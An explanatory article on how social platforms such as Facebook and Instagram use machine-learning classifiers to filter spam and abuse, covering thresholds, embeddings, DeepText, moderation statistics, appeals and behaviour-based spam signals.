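# Machine-learning text filters for spam and abuse on social platforms, and their limits

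## How a platform filters text

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube let almost anyone publish posts and comments, but each has written rules about what is not allowed. A text filter is software that reads posts and comments and picks out those that probably break the rules. Most filters today use machine learning. Engineers give a program many thousands of texts that people have already sorted, and the program learns which patterns tend to go with rule-breaking, so nobody has to write a complete list of forbidden phrases. Facebook announced an early large system for reading text, DeepText, in 2016. Ten years later its parent company, Meta, was replacing many of its human reviewers with large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions.

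Platforms use filters mainly to detect spam and abuse. Spam is unwanted content that people send in bulk or by deception, usually for gain, such as the same link to a fake giveaway posted under a thousand posts. Abuse is content that attacks, threatens, harasses or degrades people, as the platform's rules define it. It may be one sentence between two people who know each other.

That difference matters a good deal for automation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, obliges large platforms to publish figures on their moderation, and Meta (2025) reported 10.9 million spam removals on Facebook in the EU for the first half of 2025. Automated tools made more than 99% of them. Of the 1.36 million removals for bullying and harassment, the tools made about 15%. (Both counts take in images and video as well as text.)

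### Why platforms automate

Meta automates filtering because people post billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every day, more than thousands of reviewers could get through, according to its *How technology detects violations* (2023). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the two platforms' output at "hundreds of billions of pieces of content" in three months, and *Detecting violations*, an undated Meta page, lists over 15,000 reviewers. If the output was 200 billion, about the lowest number that phrase allows, 15,000 reviewers would each have to judge some 145,000 pieces a day, or five every second of an eight-hour shift, with no days off.

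Nearly all of this content is acceptable. Meta removed less than 1% of it in that quarter and estimates that it removed less than 0.1% of it wrongly. With 200 billion pieces of content, that could still mean up to 200 million wrong removals. About one removal in ten was a mistake. To make such estimates, people at Meta label a sample of removed content again, and a third person may break the tie when two disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The newest figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, are about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

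### How engineers make a classifier

Most filters rely on a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category, such as abusive or not abusive. To build one, human raters first read example comments and give each a label, the category they think it belongs to under the relevant rule.

Suppose that raters have labelled 10,000 comments. The engineers might train the classifier on 8,000 of them and set aside the other 2,000 for testing. The classifier turns each comment into numbers and uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the comment is to break the rule. A training procedure then compares the score with the raters' label. If a comment labelled abusive scores only 0.2, for example, the procedure slightly changes the classifier's internal settings so that a similar comment will score higher next time. After many rounds the scores mostly agree with the labels, but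 the classifier may only have memorised its examples. The engineers therefore run it on the 2,000 comments it was not trained on and count how often the results match the raters' labels.

The classifier's score measures how closely a text resembles earlier examples. Conversation AI, the research project behind Google's comment-scoring service Perspective, described its first model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. A comment that scores 0.96 is, by the classifier's estimate, more likely to break the rule than one that scores 0.82, but it is not necessarily nastier.

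To use the scores, the platform chooses a threshold and acts on any text that scores at or above it. The ten comments below and their scores are invented. In this example, the rule forbids insults and threats against a person, and the platform removes any comment that scores 0.8 or more.

| Comment | Raters' label | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time does the match start? | acceptable | 0.01 | publication |
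| Congratulations, you earned this. | acceptable | 0.02 | publication |
| I disagree with every word of this. | acceptable | 0.09 | publication |
| That referee ruined the game. | acceptable | 0.35 | publication |
| He called me a worthless idiot, so I blocked him. | acceptable | 0.74 | publication |
| I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends! | acceptable | 0.86 | removal (false positive) |
| I know which bus you take home. | abusive | 0.12 | publication (false negative) |
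| Shut up, you pathetic liar. | abusive | 0.82 | removal |
| Get lost, moron, nobody wants you here. | abusive | 0.91 | removal |
| You are a worthless idiot. | abusive | 0.96 | removal |

The filter gets eight of the ten right. The joke about the ending is a false positive, an acceptable text that the filter treats as a violation. The remark about the bus is a false negative, a violating text that the filter lets through. It contains no rude word, and the raters labelled it abusive only because they could see that it followed a quarrel. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.9, the filter lets the joke through, but also "pathetic liar". At 0.7, the platform also removes the comment describing an insult. To catch the remark about the bus, the platform would have to lower the threshold to 0.12, which would also remove three acceptable comments.

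Real test sets are far larger, but a good result on them can still mislead, because the comments that engineers set aside for testing usually come from the same collection as the training comments and have the same faults. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how this happened with Perspective. The model did well on the test set, and the team also audited the raters' labels. Users still found false positives, which a second audit traced to the make-up of the training comments.

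One remedy is to test tools on live material. Before fully launching a new tool, Meta has it log the actions it would take without taking them, and human reviewers check the results against current posts. After launch, engineers look for faults by tracking how many removals users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. One such fault was a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) called "a very brief period".

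### One comment, from posting to outcome

Suppose someone writes the joke from the table, "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends!", under a friend's post about a television series. On Meta's platforms, the first check happens when the person posts, according to Meta (2024). This check does not have to use a classifier. Meta also uses rate limits, which restrict how quickly an account can post or perform other actions, and matching, which looks for copies or near-copies of material Meta has already found to break its rules. Both work best against bulk posting. The joke passes both because the person has posted only twice today and Meta has not already found the sentence to break its rules.

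Matching can fail because a near-copy can mean something different from the original. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline that becomes accurate with two small changes of wording. If the matching is too loose, the platform removes the accurate version too, and if it is too strict, the platform misses a screenshot of the original.

The classifier then gives the joke a score of 0.86. At Meta, a separate system acts on this prediction. It can delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer, but it takes no action on most posts. In the first half of 2025, Meta counted only 2,119 demotions for bullying and harassment on Facebook in the EU, compared with 1.36 million removals.

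The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to an older version of comment software for news sites, describes a gentler approach. The software scored comments using Perspective, with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored above the threshold, the software warned the commenter and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the joker in our example had changed the line to "Please don't tell me how it ends!", the new score would presumably have fallen below the threshold and the comment would have appeared. If the rewritten comment still scored too high, the software withheld it until a moderator, who could see the score, had reviewed it.

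If Meta's system refers the joke to a human reviewer, the joke joins a queue that Meta ranks by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported. Much of it was trivial or plainly acceptable, and decisions about it did little to improve the classifiers. Bullying is a typical reason for referral because identifying it often depends on knowing the relationship between the people involved, as Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) explains. A reviewer who cannot settle a case can pass it to a specialist in the subject. Reviewers' decisions become labels for training the next version of the classifier, so their mistakes can enter the training data.

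### Penalties, reports and appeals

Suppose the system removes the joke without sending it to a human reviewer. The user who posted it also gets a strike, a mark against the account. Under the scale in Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning, and the next few block particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from posting anything for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth for thirty. Meta's written policy has since become stricter, and *Disabling accounts* (2025) allows thirty-day bans or removal of the account after five strikes. For the gravest violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, Meta can remove the account after a single occurrence.

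Comments that get past the filter can still be removed if a reader reports them. A person may not review the report, because Meta uses its technology to decide on reported content that the technology can analyse, but human reviewers handle all formal notices under the DSA that content is illegal. Readers who disagree with a decision to leave something up can ask for another review. On Facebook in the EU, they made 1.94 million such requests about ordinary posts and comments in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed the content in about 190,000 cases.

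Authors who appeal removals do better. In the same months they filed 2.25 million complaints, and Meta restored 786,034 pieces of content, or about 35 for every 100 complaints. This ratio is not the filter's error rate, because people who think they are in the right are more likely to appeal, some of the complaints concern older removals, and Meta cautions that a restoration does not always mean an error and that some errors stand. Spammers also skew the ratio by appealing less often. There was roughly one complaint for every 28 spam removals, but one for every four removals for bullying and harassment. Across all platforms in the EU, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counted almost 50 million reversals in two years. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) put this at about 30% of the 165 million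 decisions that users had contested.

If the joke's author loses the appeal, they can still turn to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions. Users in the EU can also go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about removed content, content left up and suspended accounts from Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Winning a case before a dispute body may not bring the comment back. Such bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025 and sided against the company in 295, but Meta reported implementing the decisions in only 32% of disputes.

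The amount of human review in this process was changing quickly in 2026. In March Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators hired through companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which cited an Axios story. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that a new system would replace the existing ones only after consistently outperforming them in tests, and that people would make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account. The promise about appeals is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that users whose accounts the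 AI had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

In November Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both their account and the company's reply that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true because the company's figures are averages, which can improve while the results for ambiguous posts or smaller languages get worse.

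## What it means for a filter to understand text

A classifier does arithmetic, so engineers have to turn a comment into numbers before the classifier can score it. They have done this in several ways over the years, and the choice matters because two comments that turn into the same numbers get the same score, however good the training. In 2016, Facebook announced that DeepText could understand posts "with near-human accuracy". That claim depended partly on which differences between texts the conversion preserved, and partly on what the engineers trained the system to predict.

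### Lists and counts

The simplest filter, a keyword list, checks only whether a comment contains certain words. Instagram introduced one in September 2016. Zarya's *Instagram Just Took a Major Step Toward Preventing Harassment* (2016) reported that users could now filter comments by words they found offensive. A list containing "idiot" catches "You are a worthless idiot", but it also catches "He called me a worthless idiot, so I blocked him", because a list cannot distinguish an insult from a report of one. It misses both "idi0t" and "I know which bus you take home", which has no word that anyone would think to list. The Next Web's *Instagram is now using AI to fight trolls and spammers* (2017) pointed out another drawback, that people keep inventing new insults.

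Facebook ran into the same trouble when it tried to find posts by people at risk of suicide. Its engineers began with keywords and phrases that experts had supplied, but people used the same words to complain about their homework, and the engineers then turned to counting words (Facebook, 2018).

The simplest version of counting, called a bag of words, records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in a comment. Training gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word turns up mostly in violating comments and negative if it turns up mostly in acceptable ones. The classifier adds up the weights to get its score. In the joke "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends!", "kill" can raise the score while "ends" lowers it, which a list cannot do. But counting ignores word order. "You are not an idiot, he is" and "He is not an idiot, you are" contain the same seven words, so they always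 get the same score, although only the second insults the person it addresses.

Engineers can recover some of the word order by counting short runs of neighbouring words, called n-grams. "You are not" and "he is not" then have separate slots. Facebook's suicide-prevention system did this with chunks of varying length, and gave a high weight to chunks that appeared much more often in posts expressing suicidal thoughts than in other posts. This requires a huge number of slots, most of them for chunks that hardly ever occur in the training texts. A chunk that differs by one letter from a familiar one counts as a different chunk and has no weight.

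### Embeddings

In its 2016 announcement, Facebook illustrated this last problem with the words "brother" and "bro". An older system might assign them the numbers 4598 and 986665, which identify the words but contain no other information about them. The classifier therefore can't learn anything about "bro" unless that exact spelling appears in the labelled examples.

An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers that places it near words of similar meaning. A training program processes a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text and adjusts each word's numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar numbers. For example, people write both "See you tonight, brother" and "See you tonight, bro", so "brother" and "bro" end up with similar numbers.

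Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, "brother" is (0.8, 0.6) and "bro" is (0.6, 0.8). A common measure of the distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Both vectors here have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the distance is 0.04. If each word instead has its own slot, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the products for any two different words are all zero, so their distance is always 1.

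| Pair | Distance with a slot per word | Distance with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| brother, bro | 1 | 0.04 |
| brother, invoice | 1 | 1 |
| bro, invoice | 1 | 1.28 |

Suppose raters have labelled many friendly comments containing "brother" and none containing "bro". The classifier might learn to multiply a word's two numbers by −2 and −1 and add the results to the comment's total. A lower total means a lower abuse score. "Brother" contributes −2.2, "bro" −2.0 and "invoice" only −0.4, so "bro" counts as friendly almost as much as "brother" does. If each word had its own slot instead, the weight for "bro" would still be zero, because no labelled comment contained it.

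Words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) looked up the nearest neighbours of some common words in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. Those of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still describes the problem in standard embedding models, with "hot" and "cold" as its example. An abuse filter could have the same problem with "love" and "hate", which both fit between "I" and "you". If the filter uses closeness to apply what it learned about "brother" to "bro", it can also apply what it learned about a cruel word to a kind one.

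Mrkšić and colleagues proposed a repair that starts from finished embeddings and pushes known opposites apart until they are at least at distance 1. It also pulls known synonyms together and otherwise tries to keep each word near its old neighbours. The method needs lists of known pairs, and the team used about 12,800 pairs of opposites and 31,800 pairs of synonyms. It also corrected some pairs that were on neither list, though "bride" and "groom" stayed too close. Labels can similarly help a filter tell opposites apart. If raters mark enough comments with "hate" as abusive and enough with "love" as acceptable, the classifier can learn to give a large weight to the small difference between the two words. For words that are rare in the labelled comments, the classifier can rely only on which words are nearby in the embedding.

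An embedding of this kind also gives each spelling a single position, whatever the word means in a given sentence. In Facebook's example, "I like blackberry", the word could mean the fruit or the phone, and its embedding blends both meanings. The classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart, and here "I like" doesn't help much, even for a person.

### Networks that use the whole sentence

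Neural networks are programs with many layers of adjustable weights, and DeepText used two designs that combine the words of a text in different ways. A convolutional network slides a narrow window along the text. At each position it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a set of learned weights, and the result is high where a certain pattern occurs. One set of weights might give a high result for "kill you" and, because the inputs are embeddings, nearly as high a result for "murder you". The network then keeps the highest result from each stretch of text. Further layers repeat the process on these results, covering longer and longer stretches. The network is good at recognizing phrases, including "not an idiot", but it keeps only a rough record of where each phrase appeared.

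The window can also slide over characters instead of words. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes a network that takes up to 1,014 characters per text, drawn from an alphabet of 70, and uses windows seven characters wide in its first layer. A word-based system treats "idi0t" as an unknown word, while a character-based one still receives four of the five characters of "idiot" in the right places. Zhang and colleagues expected such a network to pick up misspellings and emoticons without special treatment.

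A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each. When it reaches "how it ends" in the joke, the list still holds some information about "I'll kill you", so the network can learn that the later phrase changes the meaning of the earlier one. It can also distinguish the two sentences about the idiot. Because the list has a fixed size, it gradually loses information about early words in long texts. It also contains nothing about the words after "kill" when the network reaches that word, so engineers often add a second pass that runs from the end of the text to the beginning.

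Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches on eight large collections of texts. The percentages below are error rates on test texts. The news task was to sort articles into four subjects, and the review tasks were to label reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | News (120,000 training texts) | Yelp reviews (560,000) | Amazon reviews (3.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 11.19 | 7.76 | 9.60 |
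| N-gram counts | 7.96 | 4.36 | 7.98 |
| Counts of groups of similar embeddings | 16.91 | 12.67 | 18.39 |
| Recurrent network | 13.94 | 5.26 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network on words | 9.92 | 4.60 | 5.88 |
| Convolutional network on characters | 12.82 | 5.89 | 5.51 |

The old method of counting n-grams beat all the networks in the table on the two smaller collections. The character network pulled ahead only with millions of labelled texts, where it made about 30% fewer errors. The worst results came from a method that sorted words into 5,000 groups by their embeddings and then counted the groups. This may be the problem of opposites again, since if "good" and "bad" fall into one group, the counts lose the difference that decides whether a review is positive. Embeddings therefore help only when the network above them can still use the small differences between neighbouring words.

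These figures may not carry over to abuse. In the same study, the character network got 5.5% of Amazon reviews wrong when it only had to choose between positive and negative, but 41% when it had to predict the exact number of stars from one to five. That is still much better than random guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time, but the boundary between three stars and four depends on the reviewer as well as the text. The boundary between a rude comment and an abusive one is probably more like the boundary between three stars and four than the one between praise and complaint.

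In 2017, a year after DeepText, Google researchers introduced another design, the transformer. It recalculates the numbers for each word using all the other words in the text. In a much simplified version, each word's new numbers are a weighted average of its old numbers and those of the other words. For example, "blackberry" might start at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between "jam" at (1, 0) and "battery" at (0, 1). If "blackberry" and "jam" each get half the weight, "blackberry" moves to (0.75, 0.25). With "battery" in place of "jam", it moves to (0.25, 0.75), so the fruit and the phone now have different numbers. A real transformer learns which words should influence which, and repeats the recalculation over many layers. The LLMs that Meta was using to replace reviewers in 2026 are very large transformers.

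Even a transformer cannot distinguish two comments whose difference lies outside the text. "I know which bus you take home" may come from a friend offering to meet someone at the stop, or from a stranger after a quarrel. Because the words are identical, the model converts both comments into the same numbers unless engineers also include the quarrel in its input.

### What DeepText did

DeepText was a framework that Facebook's engineers could use to train a separate classifier for each task. Its convolutional and recurrent networks could work on words or characters. It drew on research by Ronan Collobert and Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind the character network. Facebook said it could process several thousand posts a second, in more than 20 languages. The rate in the title of Weinberger (2016), *Facebook Will Start Scanning 10,000 Posts a Second*, comes to 864 million posts a day.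 At the time, people were posting more than a billion items a day on Facebook, including photos and links.

Learning from characters saved engineers a lot of preparation. Previously, they had to correct misspellings and clean up the text before training, with linguists for each language, and any mistakes they made grew worse later. In *How Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Teach Computers to Read* (Vanian, 2016), Hussein Mehanna, who directed engineering for Facebook's core machine-learning groups, said that a system that learns from characters "will learn to overcome misspellings by itself".

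Facebook trained DeepText in two stages because unlabelled posts were plentiful and labelled ones were expensive. From the unlabelled posts, DeepText could learn that "taxi" and "ride" are related. But Facebook wanted to know whether the writer needed a taxi, and for that, people had to label examples such as "I need a taxi" and "I just got out of a taxi". Since the embeddings already contained much of the structure of the language, a fairly small set of labels could be enough. Facebook was also testing a way to get labels without raters. It assumed that posts on the page of the Steelers, an American football team, were about the Steelers, and used them as examples of that topic.

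The announcement also described a shared space for several languages, in which "happy birthday" and "feliz cumpleaños" should lie close together. In January 2018 Facebook explained how its engineers had built one. They trained embeddings for each language separately, so positions in one language were unrelated to those in another. In the invented numbers used above, "brother" is at (0.8, 0.6). Spanish training might put "hermano" (brother) at (−0.6, 0.8) and "factura" (invoice) at (0.8, 0.6), where English has "brother". A quarter-turn clockwise moves "hermano" to (0.8, 0.6) and "factura" to (0.6, −0.8), the positions of their English equivalents. Facebook's engineers looked for the turn that brought known translations as close together as possible, using dictionaries that a program had extracted from pairs of translated sentences. They allowed no stretching, so the distances between words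 within each language stayed the same.

Once texts in different languages are mapped into a shared space, a classifier trained on English labels can score Spanish comments. On languages absent from its training, this kind of classifier reached close to 95% of the accuracy of one trained on the language in question. The older approach of translating each text into English and then scoring it reached 82% of that accuracy. If a classifier trained on Turkish labels got 90 of 100 comments right, the shared-space classifier would get about 85 right and the translation approach about 74. The shared-space method was also 20 to 30 times faster than translation. It worked better for English, German, French, Spanish and their close relatives than for other languages, and it still had trouble with idioms such as "it's raining cats and dogs".

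All this is a real advance on lists and counts, but it does not establish "near-human accuracy". The 2016 announcement names no test and gives no score for people on the same task. Its only error figures are for networks that process text in both directions, which Facebook was still investigating. It reports error rates "as low as 20 percent" in some cases, on a task it does not specify.

Better evidence for such a claim would resemble what Mrkšić and colleagues supplied for their embeddings in the same year. They used a public test in which many people had judged how similar pairs of words are. Their best embeddings had a correlation of 0.74 with the combined human ranking, compared with 0.78 for the average individual, so readers can tell how close the embeddings came to human performance and on which task. Facebook's claim may have been true of some task, such as recognising that a post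 offers a bicycle for sale, but its announcement gave no evidence that the claim was true of detecting abuse.

Facebook listed removing "objectionable content like spam" among the things DeepText had the potential to do, but did not say that it was removing anything. Weinberger likewise wrote that it might "one day" act on spam or hate speech, and that for the moment Facebook was more interested in ranking comments than in deleting them. At the time, DeepText helped detect when someone using Messenger, the company's chat app, might want a ride. Facebook was also beginning to use it to point people with something to sell towards its sales tools.

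When Facebook added DeepText to its suicide-prevention system, it kept the older methods, and a trained reviewer still made the decision. The engineers got their best results by combining n-gram and DeepText scores, and they also used non-text information such as the time of day. Text accounted for 80% of the importance in the best version. Some of the most useful text came from friends' comments. Friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" when someone was in immediate danger and "Call anytime" under less urgent posts.

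In December 2018 Facebook released PyText, a successor to DeepText that could run kinds of model DeepText could not. Facebook planned to make PyText its main platform for processing language.

### Instagram's two filters

Instagram, which Facebook owned, was quicker to use DeepText against unwanted comments. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from an account that Nicholas Thompson, the editor-in-chief of *Wired*, published in June 2017. Other outlets summarised his account.

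Instagram first used DeepText on spam. It hired people to sort comments into spam and not spam, then used four-fifths of their decisions to train DeepText and the rest to test it, according to International Business Times' *Instagram Adds 'DeepText' Algorithm To Filter Out Offensive Comments, Harassment*. Instagram launched the filter in October 2016 without announcing it. The company was pleased with the filter but would not say exactly how much more spam it stopped than earlier methods had.

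The spam filter considered who wrote a comment as well as its text. According to the World Economic Forum's *Instagram's new filter makes internet bullies 'disappear'* (2017), it took into account whether you follow the commenter, because a comment from someone you follow is less likely to be spam than one from a stranger. TheWrap's *Instagram Uses Artificial Intelligence to Eliminate ‘Toxic’ Comments* also lists the commenter's history as a factor. So some of the success that people credited to DeepText's grasp of language may have come from information about who was writing to whom.

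On 29 June 2017, Instagram announced a second filter, for offensive comments. It launched in English only, for comments on posts and live video, while the spam filter now covered nine languages (Systrom, 2017, *Keeping Instagram a Safe Place for Self-Expression*). Kevin Systrom, Instagram's chief executive, told CBS News that the new filter was aimed at the worst 5% or so of bad comments (*Is Instagram going too far to protect our feelings?*).

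The method was the same as for spam, but the labels were harder to produce. Raters judged comments against Instagram's rules and sorted the bad ones into categories such as bullying, racism and sexual harassment. They rated at least two million comments, each at least twice, according to *Instagram launches AI system to fight mean comments* (2017). Thompson said in CBS News' *How Instagram is filtering out hate* that there were 20 raters. If so, each rater made about 200,000 judgments, which at five seconds per judgment would take about seven weeks of full-time work. Two million is also roughly the scale at which Zhang and colleagues found that character networks began to outperform n-gram counts, although DeepText also benefited from embeddings from unlabelled text.

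These labels came from Instagram's own comments. Vanian (2017), in *Instagram Turns to Artificial Intelligence to Fight Spam and Cruel Comments*, considered this the main difference from the filtering on Facebook. This matters because people write differently under holiday photos than in political arguments.

The finished system hid any comment that scored above a threshold that Instagram did not disclose. The filter was on by default, but users could turn it off for their own posts. A hidden comment was visible only to the person who wrote it, who was not notified, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instagram sets artificial intelligence loose on toxic speech and spam* (2017). Instagram wanted to stop trolls from working out how the filter behaved and getting around it.

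This was the opposite of the Coral Project's approach, in which the software warned commenters and let them rewrite. Secrecy made the filter harder to probe, but it also meant that someone whose harmless comment vanished had no reason to complain, so Instagram would hear little about false positives from the people best placed to notice them. False positives did occur. Outsiders soon found harmless sentences that similar systems flagged, and Instagram's own filter had trouble with song lyrics.

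In the same week, Richard Allan, a policy executive at Facebook, sounded much less confident. In *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017) wrote that the company was "a long way from being able to rely on machine learning and AI" to assess hate speech. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Allan was writing about deciding whether a post breaks Facebook's rules, including in close calls, and he mentioned that Facebook was itself experimenting with hiding the most obviously toxic comments. Instagram was hiding comments that closely resembled the worst examples, under a setting that users could turn off, and this takes much less understanding than deciding close calls.

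### What "understanding" claims

According to Thompson, twenty people sat in a room and marked comments as toxic or not toxic, and the machine derived a set of rules from their marks. Those rules are the weights that best reproduce the marks, so a filter of this kind predicts how its raters would mark a comment. The same comment could get a different score if the raters were different, or if the same raters used a different rulebook, even though its author meant the same thing.

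Predicting raters' labels is arguably still a kind of understanding. DeepText could distinguish people who needed a taxi from people who had just left one, in sentences that nobody had labelled, which a list of keywords cannot do. For many purposes, this is all a platform needs. If raters can tell from the words alone that a comment is spam or a crude insult, a good prediction of their label is also a good guess at what the commenter was doing.

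A classifier can match its raters' labels without understanding a post if the raters could not tell what the post meant. Allan's example was "burn flags not fags", which could be an attack on gay people, an attempt by gay people to reclaim the slur, a call to burn flags in protest or, from a British writer, advice to give up smoking. Facebook's reviewers often had to judge such posts without knowing the relationship between the people involved. A rater who sees only those four words must guess. The guess becomes the label, and the classifier learns to repeat it. If the same guess comes up in the test set, the engineers count the classifier's answer as correct.

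## Spam: why the words are only part of the evidence

A filter can't tell from the words alone what someone meant by "burn flags not fags." Spam is easier to identify because much of the evidence is in how the sender distributes a message. The platform has records of when someone opened the account, how many messages the account sent in the past hour, and which other accounts posted the same link. This is probably a large part of why Facebook can automate so much more of its spam removal than its removal of bullying and harassment.

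### What counts as spam

*Facebook Immune System* (2011), in which Stein, Chen and Mangla described the company's defences at the time, defines spam as anything the receiver did not ask for and does not want. The same message can therefore be spam to one reader and welcome to another. The engineers admitted that the definition was hard to apply worldwide, because contact that is normal in one culture is intrusive in another.

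A platform can't ask every reader in advance whether they want a post, so its written rules describe the sender's conduct. Meta's current rule, *Spam*, bans posting "at very high frequencies", whether by hand or by machine, as well as deceptive links and the buying and selling of likes, followers and accounts. An older version gave "commercial gain" as the purpose of mass posting. The current version mentions only artificially increasing viewership as the purpose, although Meta still describes spammers as typically wanting money.

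Volume, deception and motive usually go together, but not always. Suppose someone pastes a genuine charity appeal into fifty groups. The poster earns nothing from it, yet Meta's rule makes no exception for good causes. The rule also sets no number for a "very high" posting rate, and Meta may restrict slower accounts if they post repetitive content. The company had some reason to worry about well-meant copying. Stein and colleagues had seen chain letters, which might promise a donation to charity for reposting, grow within minutes to between 1% and 5% of everything users were sending each other. That much copying can bury urgent information. Most of the people passing the letters on were ordinary users who had been misled, so the engineers thought educating them was the best long-term answer.

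A fan who writes "queen" two hundred times under a singer's photos deceives nobody and gains nothing. The singer may enjoy it, though other people trying to read the comments may not. The word is harmless, but the posting rate looks automated. A rate limit seems more sensible than a strike because it stops the flood without the platform having to decide whether the account belongs to a fan or a bot.

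A single well-written scam message is the opposite case, because it is deceptive and financially motivated but not sent in bulk. It breaks Meta's spam rule if it contains a misleading link, and Meta has a separate standard for fraud and scams. It is the hardest of these cases for a spam filter because there are no copies to count.

### Why the thousandth copy is different

Spam filters check for text signals such as links, sales phrases and near-duplicates (messages that share most of their wording). They combine these with behaviour signals such as the age of the account, how fast it posts, and whether it shares a device or an internet address with other accounts. Each signal is weak alone, because small businesses also use sales phrases and every account is new at some point.

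Suppose a comment reads "This little shop saved my weekend!" and links to an online shop, and that 1 in 100 comments with such wording is spam. The odds of spam are then 1 to 99. Each further fact about the comment multiplies these odds by the share of spam for which the fact is true, divided by the share of ordinary comments for which it is true.

| What the filter knows | True of spam | True of ordinary comments | Odds multiplied by | Probability of spam so far |
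|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words and the link | – | – | – | 1% |
| It is the thousandth copy in an hour | 10% | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| The account is less than a week old | 50% | 2% | 25 | 72% |
| Twenty other accounts posting it share the same internet address | 30% | 1% | 30 | 98.7% |

The first copy and the thousandth contain the same words, so a filter that used only the text would give both a 1% probability of being spam. Adding the behaviour signals raises the probability for the thousandth to 98.7%. The platform must still find and remove the 999 copies already published.

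The count alone raises the probability only to 9%, because ordinary people also write identical messages. A thousand may write "Happy birthday!" in the same hour. If the thousandth copy of the shop comment came from an old account with no such shared address, the probability would be about 3.5%. The calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the signals as independent, when new accounts and shared addresses tend to occur together. A trained classifier can learn to account for that overlap.

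Facebook's Immune System counted how often users had posted a link in the past hour and, in a slower daily calculation, how many different users had posted it. Analysts could combine text and behaviour in one rule. In a published example, a private message went to the spam folder if it contained a link, scored above 0.41 on a classifier for fake accounts and above 0.74 on a classifier for bad links. In March 2011 the system was making 25 billion checks a day.

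Facebook's engineers favoured signals that were hard for spammers to change. Facebook once caught phishing messages, which trick people into revealing their passwords, by their predictable subject lines. The senders responded by inserting punctuation and images. When Facebook used internet addresses instead, the spammers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers, which was much harder than adding punctuation. The engineers also valued speed over accuracy. They preferred a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack would affect 100,000.

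Gao, Chen and colleagues (2012) built a filter that grouped similar messages into campaigns and classified each campaign as a whole. At its best, it caught 81% of the spam among Facebook wall posts and wrongly flagged 0.19% of the ordinary posts. This approach suits spam because a campaign has properties that a single message lacks, such as the number of accounts involved. But it depends on the messages being similar enough to group.

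### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook later used connections to judge whole accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that had been running there for more than two years. It looked for abusive accounts that had evaded other checks, including fake accounts, hijacked accounts and accounts that spread spam or scams.

A spammer can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. Deep Entity Classification (DEC) therefore described each account through the people and things connected to it, such as friends, groups, devices and internet addresses. A feature might be the average age of the friends' accounts, or the number of accounts that had logged in from the same phone. If someone used a script to register 500 accounts from one internet address, each might look normal alone, but its features would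 reflect the other 499.

DEC usually went two steps out from an account, for example to friends of friends. To limit computation, it used at most 50 neighbours for each feature, chosen at random if there were more. It still produced more than 20,000 features per account.

The engineers left out the account's own features. In an experimental spam model, they had included whether a user posted links. Spammers post links much more often than other people, so the model came to rely on that feature and flagged almost everyone who posted a link. A spammer who discovered this could have evaded the model by putting the web address in a photo.

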